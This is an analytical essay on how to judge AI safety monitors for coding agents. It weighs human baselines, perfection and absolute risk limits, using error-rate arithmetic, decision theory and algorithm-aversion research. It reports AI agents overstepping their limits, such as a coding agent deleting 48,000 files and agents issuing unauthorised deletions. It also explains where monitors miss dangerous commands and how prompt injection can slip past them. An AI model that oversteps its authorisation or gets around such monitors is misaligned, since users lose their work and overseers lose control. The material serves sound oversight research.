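# Should AI safety monitors be judged against human error rates or against perfection?

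## What safety monitors do and what they can be compared with

A safety monitor is an AI system that reviews what another system does or writes, then allows it, blocks it or flags it for attention. Many monitors review the work of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and calling other software. People used to do this reviewing, with programmers reading and approving each command an agent proposed. Agents now run for hours, often several at once, and companies have handed much of the reviewing to a second model. That model makes mistakes, as human reviewers did, and anyone deciding whether to rely on a monitor has to choose a standard for judging them.

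### A deletion that needs approval

In September 2026 the technology press reported that a coding agent had deleted about 48,000 files by mistake. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, identified the agent as Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, and said the deletion took just over 100 seconds. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent was repairing software that analyses historical stock-options data, which included rebuilding a testing environment. During this work it encountered junctions, which are Windows folders that point to files stored elsewhere. The agent treated them as ordinary folders, followed them into the live working files and deleted those files. It also damaged the project's version history beyond recovery.

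If a person reviews a command like that one before the agent runs it, they see a prompt with the text of the command and a choice to approve or refuse. The command looks routine because it clears out a test folder in the middle of a job they asked for. To see the danger, they have to think about where the folder leads. This may also be their fiftieth prompt of the afternoon, and people who must approve many requests, nearly all harmless, pay less and less attention (approval fatigue).

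A second AI model acting as the reviewer also answers allow or block, but it may work from different information. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that stands in for the human approver and, in the original design, reads only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the monitor to allow a command, and removes the results of earlier commands because an attacker can hide instructions there. This monitor would therefore not see a folder listing that revealed the junctions. A person at the keyboard could have scrolled up and read it, though a tired one probably would not have.

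Other deletions are dangerous only if the user didn't authorise them. In an example that Anthropic adapted from its own incident log, a user told the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning outdated parallel versions of a project's code. The agent listed the branches on the remote server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The monitor is meant to block this command because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on one computer. The same command would have been fine if the user had asked for exactly that deletion. Labelling a command as dangerous therefore partly requires judging what the user authorised, so every error rate for a monitor or a person depends on who labelled the cases.

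### Before the action or after it

A blocking monitor can stop a command before it runs. Claude Code's auto mode is one. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes another, which OpenAI built for its coding agent Codex. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files and edit a designated folder but cannot, for instance, reach the internet. It has to ask for permission to do anything outside the sandbox. The user used to answer these requests, but under Auto-review a separate agent does.

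Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative count of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay inside the sandbox without review and 720 go to the reviewing agent. The agent approves 713 and denies 7. After four of the denials Codex finds a safer way to carry on, and after the other three it stops and asks the user. Manual approval would have interrupted a person 720 times instead of three. Auto mode also goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

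The alternative is to let the agent act and read the record later. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* covers how AI companies do this with the agents they use for their own research and engineering. Monitors go through transcripts of finished work and flag whatever looks suspicious. Human reviewers then decide whether the flagged activity is a real concern and how to respond. The reviewers act more like investigators than gatekeepers, and they depend on the monitor's flags to know where to look.

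Human reviewers also see very few of the transcripts that monitors flag. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collected the figures that companies had published. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform. After further automated filtering and summarising, people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000.

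Delay is the other weakness of after-the-fact review. Pistillo and colleagues split it into the time from action to flag, from flag to human review, and from review to remedy. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, the monitor raised a flag within 15 minutes, a person began looking three minutes later, and the run ended two and a half hours after that. This could be quick enough for slow sabotage of a research project, but a flag after 15 minutes would have been too late to save the 48,000 files, which were gone in under two minutes.

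A blocking monitor usually replaces an identifiable person, the user who would otherwise have answered the prompt, so it is natural to compare it with people. An after-the-fact monitor often replaces no one. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that the Anthropic platform produces 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People could still be tested on a sample of those transcripts, but for nearly all of them the practical alternative to the monitor is no review.

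### Counting the errors

Take an invented count of 1,000 deletion commands, of which 10 are dangerous, and a reviewer (person or model) who decides on each.

| | Reviewer allows | Reviewer blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Harmless commands | 970 | 20 | 990 |
| All commands | 972 | 28 | 1,000 |

The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of dangerous cases that the reviewer lets through, here 2 of 10, or 20%. The false alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless cases that the reviewer blocks or flags, here 20 of 990, or about 2%. The base rate is the share of all reviewed cases that are dangerous, here 10 of 1,000, or 1%.

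When dangerous commands are rare, most of the commands a monitor blocks can be harmless even if its false alarm rate is low. The reviewer in the table has a false alarm rate of only 2%, but 20 of the 28 commands it blocked were harmless. Overall accuracy is also close to useless for judging a monitor, because a reviewer who approved everything without reading would be right 990 times out of 1,000 and would miss every dangerous command.

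Reducing a monitor's misses also tends to increase its false alarms. Auto mode's monitor works in two steps for this reason. A fast filter, instructed to err on the side of blocking, gives a yes or no on each command it receives. Only the commands it flags go to a slower check that reasons about the case. The slower check clears most of the false alarms but lets a few more dangerous commands through. An operator could use the first step alone as a stricter monitor, but it would interrupt far more often. A claim that a monitor misses less than people do is therefore incomplete without the false alarm rates of both.

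A monitor's miss rate also depends on which cases are counted. Auto-review does not check what Codex does inside its sandbox, so any harm done there does not appear in Auto-review's miss rate. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say that other kinds of monitoring have to cover it. In after-the-fact systems, a dangerous transcript can be missed at several points. The monitor may not cover it, may fail to flag it, or may flag it only for a later filter to discard it, and a person may wrongly clear it at the end. GovAI complains that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag test attacks but not how often those attacks get through the later filters and reach a person. Pistillo and colleagues propose an end-to-end miss rate, the share of deliberately planted flaws that get past the combined system of monitors and people. The flaws have to be planted because nobody knows how many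 real cases went unnoticed.

### Three standards

The **human baseline** is the pair of error rates that human reviewers have on the same cases, under stated conditions. Developers who replace approval prompts tend to use this baseline, understandably, because their users would otherwise have the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the company's testing as a comparison with "an average user clicking through prompts", whom auto mode had to match or beat on safety. This standard allows misses as long as people would have missed at least as much.

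The **perfection standard** requires that a monitor make no serious error before anyone uses it. People more often imply this standard than state it, by treating one bad miss as proof that the monitor should never have gone into service. Security engineers have a better argument for something close to it, because they face opponents who choose the cases. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison discusses products that advertise catching 95% of attacks on agents, and writes that in web application security "95% is very much a failing grade". If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker would probably succeed at least once in 14 attempts. Real attackers also learn from their failures and can reuse whatever works.

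Willison does not hold every kind of error to this standard. When auto mode became the default, Willison (2026) accepted that it beats constantly asking people to approve actions. He worried less about agents doing damage by accident than about prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. For prompt injection, he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results, and he preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. Because no monitor meets a near-perfection standard, in practice such standards often become a case for some other protection. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI concede this, warning that Auto-review "should not be treated as a guarantee of security". Anthropic answers that a monitor can be well worth having without being flawless.

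An **absolute limit** is a maximum level of remaining risk that applies regardless of how well people perform. Regulators of hazardous industries such as nuclear power and aviation tend to set limits on how often an accident may happen, so a machine that performs better than its operator can still exceed the limit.

Whether a monitor meets an absolute limit depends on the number of commands and the base rate, which a comparison with people can leave out. The expected number of dangerous commands that get through is the number of commands, times the base rate, times the miss rate. For the table above, that is 1,000 × 1% × 20%, or 2. Suppose human reviewers would have let through 5 of the same 10 dangerous commands, with as many false alarms. The monitor then beats the human baseline but fails the perfection standard. Now suppose the operator runs 1,000 such commands a day and will accept one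 missed deletion a year. The monitor would let through about 730 a year, so it fails the absolute limit too. But if a better agent brought the base rate down to one in a million, the monitor would meet the limit with the same miss rate, letting through about one dangerous command every 14 years.

Human reviewers can also exceed the limit. If both they and the monitor do, choosing the better of the two does not solve the problem, and the operator has to change something else, such as what the agent can reach or whether backups exist. Many of the Reddit users who discussed the 48,000 files similarly criticised the lack of a remote backup.

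### Which human?

"As good as a human" can mean at least three very different standards. The human may be a typical user who is halfway through a project and tired of prompts, a careful expert who reads every command and knows the system, or a person who works with a monitor's help.

Anthropic has judged its auto mode monitor against more than one baseline. In its first account of auto mode, the company wrote that whether the monitor's miss rate is acceptable "depends on what you're comparing against". It called auto mode a substantial improvement for users who had switched off permission checks altogether, and so had no reviewer, but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves each action by hand. By August 2026 Anthropic was comparing auto mode with the average user, and on that basis it made auto mode the default. The same announcement still advises people to review high-stakes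 changes to live systems themselves. These positions are consistent, but they imply comparing the monitor with a distracted person for routine coding and an attentive one for critical infrastructure.

The same person may use auto mode for some tasks and closely supervise others. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* profiles an engineer named Kai who uses auto mode for all of his coding and often runs three or four sessions at once. When Claude Code reviews a colleague's proposed change for him, he switches back to interactive mode and checks each review himself, because that work affects other teams.

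A person assisted by a monitor is harder to use as a comparison. Someone reviewing three requests that a monitor has flagged as suspicious has more time for each than someone reviewing 720 unsorted ones, and a larger share of them is likely to be dangerous, so error rates from one setting do not apply to the other. The person also cannot catch what the monitor misses. Suppose the monitor in the table sends its 28 blocked commands to an expert, who rightly clears all 20 harmless ones but wrongly clears one of the 8 dangerous ones. Together they miss 3 of the 10 dangerous commands, where the monitor alone missed 2, but they raise no false alarms. Whether that is better depends on how serious each kind of error is.

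Whichever human an organisation picks for the comparison, it needs that person's actual error rates. Other fields measure these by testing people on cases with known answers. Pistillo and colleagues cite American airport security, where the authorities project images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray feeds and record how often the screeners notice. Clinical laboratories in the United States must process samples whose results the testers know but the laboratory does not. As of November 2026, according to Pistillo and colleagues, nobody had published a comparable test of the people who review what AI monitors flag. Such a test would probably understate their error rates somewhat, since reviewers behave differently when they suspect they are being tested.

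## What errors cost under each standard

Of two reviewers, the one that misses less usually raises more false alarms, so choosing between them requires deciding how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Decision theory uses that judgement to set a rule for deciding each case and to calculate a weighted total of each monitor's errors.

### A single decision

Suppose a monitor puts the probability that a command is dangerous at p. Let C_M be the cost of a miss and C_FA the cost of a false alarm, and count correct decisions as free. Allowing the command has an expected cost of p × C_M, because with probability p it does its damage. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FA, because with probability 1 − p it was harmless. Blocking is cheaper when the first amount is larger than the second, which rearranges to:

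block when p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_M)

If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a code change with a 20% chance of failing. A reviewer should accept it if the two errors are equally bad and reject it if a miss is ten times as bad.

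The rule can also be used in reverse, to infer from people's choices how bad they consider each kind of error. In *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a paper on evaluating medical tests, Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) consider a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

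Even a reviewer who applied this rule flawlessly would make both kinds of error. Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that it can be rational to refuse a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate. A monitor with a 9% threshold should also allow commands that have a 5% chance of being dangerous, and one in 20 of those will be dangerous. The only way to rule out misses is to treat a miss as infinitely bad, which lowers the threshold to zero and forces the monitor to block everything that carries any risk.

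AI reviewers do not reliably follow the rule when told how errors are penalized. Kudum and colleagues showed four reviewing models the same code changes twice, first with equal penalties for errors and then with a tenfold penalty for accepting a faulty change. The models' estimates of the probability of failure should not have changed, because the evidence was identical, but they moved by 14 to 17 percentage points on average, in no consistent direction. For three of the four models, the shift was larger than the normal variation between runs. One model often repeated the threshold in its instructions as its own estimate. Under the tenfold penalty, all four made decisions that incurred larger penalties than rejecting every change would have.

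Kudum and colleagues did better by asking the models for the probability that a change was faulty, without mentioning costs, and applying the threshold in ordinary code. At equal costs, this method accepted about 60% of the changes. At ten to one it accepted none, which still led to a lower cost than following the models' own decisions. Half of the changes in the test were faulty, so a reviewer would need strong evidence to lower the probability of a fault from 50% to below 9%.

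### A whole monitor

Across many commands, the base rate matters too. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, give the expected cost of a classifier per case, which for a monitor is:

base rate × miss rate × C_M + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate × C_FA

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for the monitor in auto mode. The monitor's fast filter alone had a false alarm rate of 8.5% and a miss rate of 6.6%. Adding a slower check cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

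Suppose 10,000 commands reach the monitor and 10 of them are dangerous, a base rate invented for this example. The fast filter alone would raise about 849 false alarms and miss 0.7 dangerous commands. The full pipeline would raise 40 false alarms and miss 1.7. The fast filter alone would therefore catch about one more dangerous command but raise about 809 more false alarms. Based on the unrounded figures, it is the better choice only if one miss is worse than about 780 false alarms.

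The same calculation can include the two crudest policies, allowing everything and blocking everything.

| Policy | False alarms | Misses | Cheapest when one miss costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 0 | 10 | less than about 5 false alarms |
| Full pipeline | 40 | 1.7 | about 5 to 780 false alarms |
| Fast filter alone | 849 | 0.7 | about 780 to 14,000 false alarms |
| Block everything | 9,990 | 0 | more than about 14,000 false alarms |

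The break-even points depend heavily on the share of commands that are dangerous. If 100 of the 10,000 commands were dangerous, using the fast filter alone would be worthwhile once a miss was more than 77 times as harmful as a false alarm. If only one were dangerous, a miss would have to be about 7,800 times as harmful. A better-behaved agent therefore justifies a more lenient monitor, provided that the agent's rare mistakes are no worse than before.

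A false alarm in auto mode usually leads to one retry, in which the agent learns of the block and looks for another way to do the job. If a retry takes ten seconds, 780 of them take a little over two hours, and many accidental deletions take longer than that to repair. On time alone, this seems to favour the stricter setting. But false alarms do more harm as they accumulate, because auto mode goes back to asking the user after 20 blocks in a session. With a false alarm rate of 8.5%, the stricter monitor would reach that limit after about 235 harmless commands, compared with 5,000 at 0.4%, and would then return decisions to the tired user it was supposed to replace.

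Some organisations price both human review and undetected errors. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) studied a system that checks online content and can pass difficult cases to a person. The paper priced reviews by the reviewers' hourly pay and undetected errors by the customers the company would lose. A review cost about 64% as much as an error. The price of an error leaves out harm to people who see the content, unless that harm drives customers away. Coding agents also harm people other than their operator, for example by deleting a colleague's work, so an operator that counts only its own losses will choose too lenient a monitor.

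The formula also works only if ten misses do ten times as much harm as one, so it fails when harm grows faster than the number of misses.

### The rates behind the calculation

Anthropic measured the two error rates on different sets of commands. The false alarm rates come from 10,000 real commands that its employees' agents issued. The miss rates come from 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, so their margin of error is wide. An employee had refused the command in some of those cases, and a later check had flagged it in others. The set therefore excludes dangerous commands that nobody noticed, and a monitor might well miss a larger share of those.

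Anthropic also tested auto mode on 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data to outsiders. The fast filter missed 1.8% of these and the full pipeline missed 5.7%. At those miss rates, the break-even point between the two settings rises from 780 false alarms to about 2,100.

Outside tests have produced much worse figures. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites one that found a miss rate as high as 81%. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Claude Code's monitor let through 13 of the 24 commands (54%) that went beyond what the user had authorised, and blocked 19 of 52 authorised commands (37%). Codex's monitor missed 93%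 of unauthorised commands, and Qwen Code's missed 80%.

Assuming again that 10 in 10,000 commands are dangerous, the Claude Code figures from this test make the monitor worth having only if a miss does more harm than about 800 false alarms. With Anthropic's figures, the threshold is about 5. This gap probably overstates how much the two sets of figures disagree, because Yang, Zhou and colleagues chose tasks where the limits of the user's permission were hard to work out, and ordinary coding contains far more obviously harmless commands. An operator whose agents mostly do this kind of maintenance would still be unwise to rely on Anthropic's figures.

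### Why tuning cannot remove both errors

A monitor in effect scores each command for how dangerous it looks, and tuning changes the score at which it blocks. If some harmless commands score higher than some dangerous ones, no cut-off separates the two groups. Provost and Fawcett plot the available settings on a graph of the false alarm rate against the share of dangerous cases caught. Tuning moves a monitor along a curve from one corner, where it never raises an alarm, to the opposite corner, where it always does. The curve reaches a third corner, perfect classification, only if the scores of the two groups do not overlap.

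Some errors about permission are unavoidable. Suppose two users ask their agents to clean up old branches and both agents issue the same command, but only one user meant to include the copies on the server. A monitor that receives only the request and the command has identical information in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them, whatever its cut-off. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined were about permission. The monitor had usually identified the command as destructive but wrongly treated something the user said earlier as authorisation. Anthropic tried rewording the monitor's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

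Comparisons between models show a similar trade-off. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, tested 22 language models as monitors on 3,010 examples, half of which contained misbehaviour. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, but the correlation was only moderate (−0.54). Many of the models did worse than some rival on both errors, so replacing one of them with that rival would reduce both.

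*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a way of choosing a monitor's cut-off that guarantees missed detections stay below a chosen level, but the false alarm rate is high when that level is low. Yang, Zhou and colleagues accidentally produced an extreme case when they gave Claude Code's monitor a stronger model. Misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24, but false alarms on a separate set of 224 authorised commands rose from 23 to 134. The stronger model had refused to answer every time the monitor's second step called it, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

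Giving a monitor better information can reduce both misses and false alarms, which adjusting its cut-off cannot do. Of the 143 unauthorised commands that Yang, Zhou and colleagues collected from the three agents, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. The researchers added a sentence to each request stating which files or jobs the agent could touch. When Claude Code's monitor judged the same commands again, its miss rate fell from 67% to 8% and its false alarm rate from 42% to 2%. This is close to a best case, since the added sentences contained the rules that the researchers had used to label the commands. In 384 new runs with these sentences included, no agent proposed an unauthorised command, so the base rate of such commands fell too. An operator who wants fewer misses may get more from writing clearer instructions than from looking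 for a better cut-off.

### What takes the monitor's place

If a monitor is rejected because it makes errors, the commands must be reviewed some other way or go unreviewed. Harold Demsetz's *Information and Efficiency* (1969) described the same mistake among economists who compared existing institutions with an ideal, found a gap, and concluded that the institutions were inefficient. Demsetz called this the "nirvana approach" and argued for comparing real institutions with one another. Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) quotes the passage at length, including three fallacies that Demsetz thought the approach encouraged.

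All three fallacies have counterparts in arguments about monitors. The "grass greener" fallacy is to assume that the alternative must be better because the monitor has failed. The "free lunch" fallacy is to demand fewer misses without counting the extra false alarms. The "people could be different" fallacy is to assume that users would read every prompt carefully if the monitor were gone. According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks switched off. Nearly half of command-line users of Claude Code have written standing rules that allow almost any command.

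In the earlier example of 10,000 commands, auto mode misses 1.7 of the 10 dangerous ones. If the user would otherwise switch off all checks, rejecting auto mode leads to 8.3 more misses. If the user would click through prompts like the paid testers in an Anthropic experiment, who caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, rejecting auto mode leads to about 7 more. But if the alternative is an expert who catches everything, rejecting auto mode prevents 1.7 misses. At ten seconds per command, the expert would need almost 28 hours to read all 10,000, or about 16 hours for each miss prevented. That is far too long for most routine coding but could be worthwhile to protect a hospital's patient records.

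False alarms and misses must both be compared with the same alternative. Elkan warns that measuring losses from different baselines produces contradictory results. A company that counts the interruptions its monitor saves relative to careful manual approval must also count the misses it adds relative to careful manual approval, not relative to a distracted user.

Demsetz still accepted that an analyst may measure every practical option against a perfect one and choose the option that falls least short. For monitors, this means counting the dangerous commands that each option lets through. Human review is one of those options, and people misuse the perfection standard when they apply it only to the machine.

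### When people set the bar too low

By Demsetz's argument, an operator should choose the best available option, which may still be a bad one. If people catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, a monitor that catches 20% does better but still lets 80% through. Willison made a milder version of this point about auto mode, noting that it would still have allowed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment.

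Suppose the 10,000 commands produce work worth 50 hours of a programmer's time, and the average miss takes 40 hours to repair. With auto mode, 1.7 misses take 68 hours to repair, so the operator loses time by running the agent. With distracted users answering the prompts, 8.6 misses take about 345 hours. Auto mode misses about a fifth as many as the users it replaces, but on these invented figures the operator should use neither and would do better to keep the agent away from anything that takes 40 hours to repair.

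A lower miss rate can also encourage people to run more commands. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode missed about an eighth as many dangerous commands as the testers did. If users responded by running eight times as many commands, as much damage would get through as before. Anthropic has reported much smaller growth so far. It says business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, though that is only a rough measure of how many commands their agents run.

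Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, raise a related objection to AI companies judging the risk of their models against rival models. They accept that comparison with a baseline is generally sensible, and list human performance among the possible baselines. But accidents tend to increase with the number of people exposed, regardless of how a product compares with its rivals. They also warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which each small increase in risk looks acceptable and nobody notices the total. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* makes the same criticism of developers who take the riskiest models already available as their starting point. The same could happen with monitors if each new one only had to perform nearly as well as the last. If each replacement missed 10% more than the one before, the tenth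 would miss about 2.6 times as much as the original.

The human baseline is still useful. When the work will go ahead anyway and the only choice is between prompts and a monitor, the right way to decide is to compare their errors and the consequences of those errors, even if both options are poor. Deciding whether the work should go ahead requires an absolute limit instead. The perfection standard is most useful after the operator has chosen a monitor, because the remaining misses show where the monitor needs backups or the agent needs tighter restrictions.

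In the example above, the operator could decide whether to run the agent by comparing its own gains and losses. That no longer works if the damage falls on customers or strangers, because the operator keeps the 50 hours of work while someone else pays for the repairs. The people at risk, or a regulator acting for them, then have good reason to want a say in setting the limit.

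## Experiments on how people react to machine errors

Psychologists have found that people sometimes judge a machine's mistake more harshly than a person's. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to choose a worse human judge over a better algorithm, especially after seeing the algorithm err. People who set a standard for a monitor have usually heard about particular mistakes as well as error rates, and those prone to algorithm aversion might demand near-perfection from the monitor while tolerating a human reviewer who misses more. The experiments mostly concern forecasts and advice rather than safety monitoring, and their results conflict more than the popularity of the term suggests.

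### Betting on the worse forecaster

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with 361, 206, 410, 1,036 and 354 participants. In three, participants read real business students' applications and forecast each student's percentile rank among their classmates. In the other two, they ranked US states by the number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same kinds of data. Participants then chose whether the model's forecasts or a person's would determine their cash bonus. In the first experiment, this choice covered ten students, and each forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual rank earned $1.

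Four of the experiments varied what participants saw before choosing. Some watched the model make 10 or 15 forecasts and learned the true results. Others made the forecasts themselves and learned how they had done. A third group saw both sets of results side by side, and a control group saw neither.

The model was more accurate than people in all four experiments. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's when predicting outcomes for students and 90–97% larger for states. Yet in every experiment, people who had watched the model were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Two pieces of teaching material, *An example data analysis* and *Reproducing the original findings*, give the exact counts for two of the experiments. The last row of the table combines those counts with statistical tests from the original paper.

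| What participants had seen | Chose the model: students (361 people) | Chose the model: states (1,036 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% | 54% |
| Their own forecasts | 63% | 60% |
| The model's forecasts | 26% | 44% |
| Both | 23% | 42% |
| Both, with the model more accurate | 31% | 45% |

Across the five experiments, 610 of the 741 people who saw both sets of forecasts (82%) saw the model do better. In the student task, 31% of those people chose the model, compared with 64% of people who had never seen it forecast. Only 2 of the 29 people who had matched or beaten the model chose it, so seeing it win did make people somewhat more likely to choose it. The result for people who saw the model win was not statistically significant in the smaller of the two experiments on states.

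Aversion was also weaker in the table's second experiment, where watching the model reduced the share of people who chose it from 57% to 43%, compared with a fall from 64% to 24% in the first. This may be because the model's advantage was much larger in the second experiment, which used states, but the two experiments also drew on different groups of people.

Participants trusted themselves more when the task seemed easy. In the experiment with 206 people, everyone saw both sets of forecasts, but the accuracy required for a bonus varied. People who only had to come within 20 percentiles were more confident in their own forecasts, and less likely to choose the model, than people with stricter targets. Confidence in the model was about the same across groups.

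### Why people lose confidence

Dietvorst and colleagues argue that people lose confidence in a machine faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. In the student experiment, people who had not seen the model forecast rated their confidence in it at about 3.1 out of 5, while those who had seen it forecast rated theirs at about 2.6. Seeing the model forecast significantly reduced confidence in it in all four experiments, but seeing the human forecast significantly reduced confidence in the human in only one, where the forecaster was someone other than the participant.

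Some of this lost confidence was justified. The control group in the student experiment guessed that the model would come within five percentiles 47% of the time. Judging by the bonuses, the model did so about 18% of the time and people did so about 14% of the time. Participants who watched only the model learned that it was much worse than they had expected, but they did not learn how badly they would do themselves. They later estimated its success rate at 28% and their own at 33%, so betting on themselves was consistent with their beliefs.

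The choice made by people who saw both sets of results is harder to defend. On average, they estimated the model's success rate at 37% and their own at 32%, but 77% of them bet on themselves. Across the experiments, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human.

A second proposed cause is the expectation that machines should be perfect, which automation researchers call the perfect automation schema. Someone who holds it expects a machine to work almost without fault and tends to conclude that it is broken when it errs. Participants in the larger experiment on states did expect too much of the model. The control group thought it would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but its actual rate was equivalent to 6. People who had watched it still expected about 15.

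But these participants overestimated themselves by an even larger factor, expecting to get 17 ranks exactly right when people managed about 2. People who had practised expected only about 8. Their expectations of themselves had fallen by roughly the same proportion as expectations of the model, yet they were not significantly less likely to bet on themselves. High expectations alone therefore don't explain why the model lost more support. Over 40% of those who had watched the model still chose it, so many people did not consider an imperfect model useless.

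In every group that answered the question, participants thought the model more likely than a person to get a forecast exactly right, so a belief that only a person could be perfect doesn't explain why they chose people either. In the larger experiment on states, watching the model reduced the share who chose it from 63% to 55% even among participants who thought it more likely to be exactly right.

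In later work, described in Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti suggested that people will accept some very bad forecasts for a better chance of very good ones. This would be a poor reason to prefer human reviewers to a monitor, because the best a reviewer can do on any command is give the right answer. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2024) lists other possible causes, including moral qualms and a wish to stay in control.

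### Letting people change the output

People may be more willing to use an imperfect model if they have some control over its forecasts. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked participants to predict school students' maths results and offered them a model that was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. When they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and 73% chose it when they could overrule half of the forecasts.

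A second experiment, with 816 people, varied how much participants could adjust the model's forecasts. When they could make no changes, 47% chose to use the model, compared with 68% when they could change forecasts by up to 2 percentiles. The figure was 71% when the limit was 5 or 10 percentiles, so a small amount of control was nearly as attractive as a larger amount.

Small adjustments also did little harm to accuracy. In a third experiment, people who chose to adjust the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, about the same as people who used its forecasts unchanged (18.2). People who chose unlimited adjustment were off by 20.3, and people who ignored the model by 24.5. In an airline task that Dietvorst and colleagues reported in an earlier draft, letting people replace 10 of the 20 forecasts raised the share who chose the model from 47% to 77%,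 but people given this option were no more accurate than those who had to use all of the model's forecasts or none.

If a monitor can only allow or block a command, users cannot adjust its decision by two percentiles. The nearest equivalent is letting them overrule some decisions, but overruling a correct block causes a miss. An operator could let users add blocks but not remove them. This would avoid extra misses but cause more false alarms. These experiments do not show whether such one-sided control would be enough to make people accept the monitor.

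Other remedies have had modest effects on average. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025) combined 32 experiments in *Interaction Context is Key* and found an overall effect of 0.23, which is usually considered small. Changes to the setting in which people use an algorithm worked better, with an effect of 0.55. The authors suggest telling people how many others found the algorithm useful. For a safety monitor this could backfire, since popularity is poor evidence of a low miss rate.

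### When people prefer the machine

People often start out trusting algorithms more than they trust other people. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, gave participants identical advice and changed only its label. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice of 163 pounds (the true weight was 164) and guessed again. People who thought the advice came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way towards it, compared with 30% for people who thought it came from other participants.

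This difference had a Cohen's d of 0.42, meaning the gap between the two groups' averages was 0.42 times the typical spread within a group. Logg and colleagues found a similar effect (0.44) when people predicted romantic attraction, a task where one might expect them to distrust a formula. The team also asked 119 researchers to predict that result, and on average they expected the opposite.

Logg and colleagues used the airline task from Dietvorst and colleagues, but did not show participants anyone's past forecasts. They found that 88% of people chose the algorithm over another participant, while 66% chose it over themselves. Professionals in national security gave little weight to advice, whether it came from an algorithm or from other people, and their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary participants who received an algorithm's advice.

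Logg and colleagues point out that these results are compatible with the 2015 experiments, because their own participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. The control groups in 2015 also tended to prefer the model. Other researchers have nevertheless cited the 2015 paper as evidence that people distrust algorithms in general.

*Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, a paper on when people abandon AI after an error, is harder to reconcile with the 2015 results. In its experiments, participants learned how large the AI's or the human forecaster's previous error had been. The paper reports that aversion disappeared as the AI's error got smaller or the human's got larger, and that people did not abandon the AI when the two errors were equal. They turned against it when its error was larger than they expected a person's to be. In effect, these participants judged the AI against a human baseline.

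The difference may come from how people learned about the errors. In 2015, participants watched one miss after another and had to work out who was doing better overall. Stating each side's error makes that comparison easy. One experiment that Dietvorst and colleagues reported in 2016 fits this explanation. They told 2,014 people that either an algorithm or another person was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. With no adjustments allowed, 46% were willing to use the algorithm's forecasts instead of their own, but only 21% were willing to use the other person's. An operator who wants people to judge a monitor fairly would therefore do well to publish its error rates next to those of human reviewers, rather than only a list of incidents.

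Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, found no aversion either when participants evaluated answers to economic questions from people and algorithms.

### Averages across many studies

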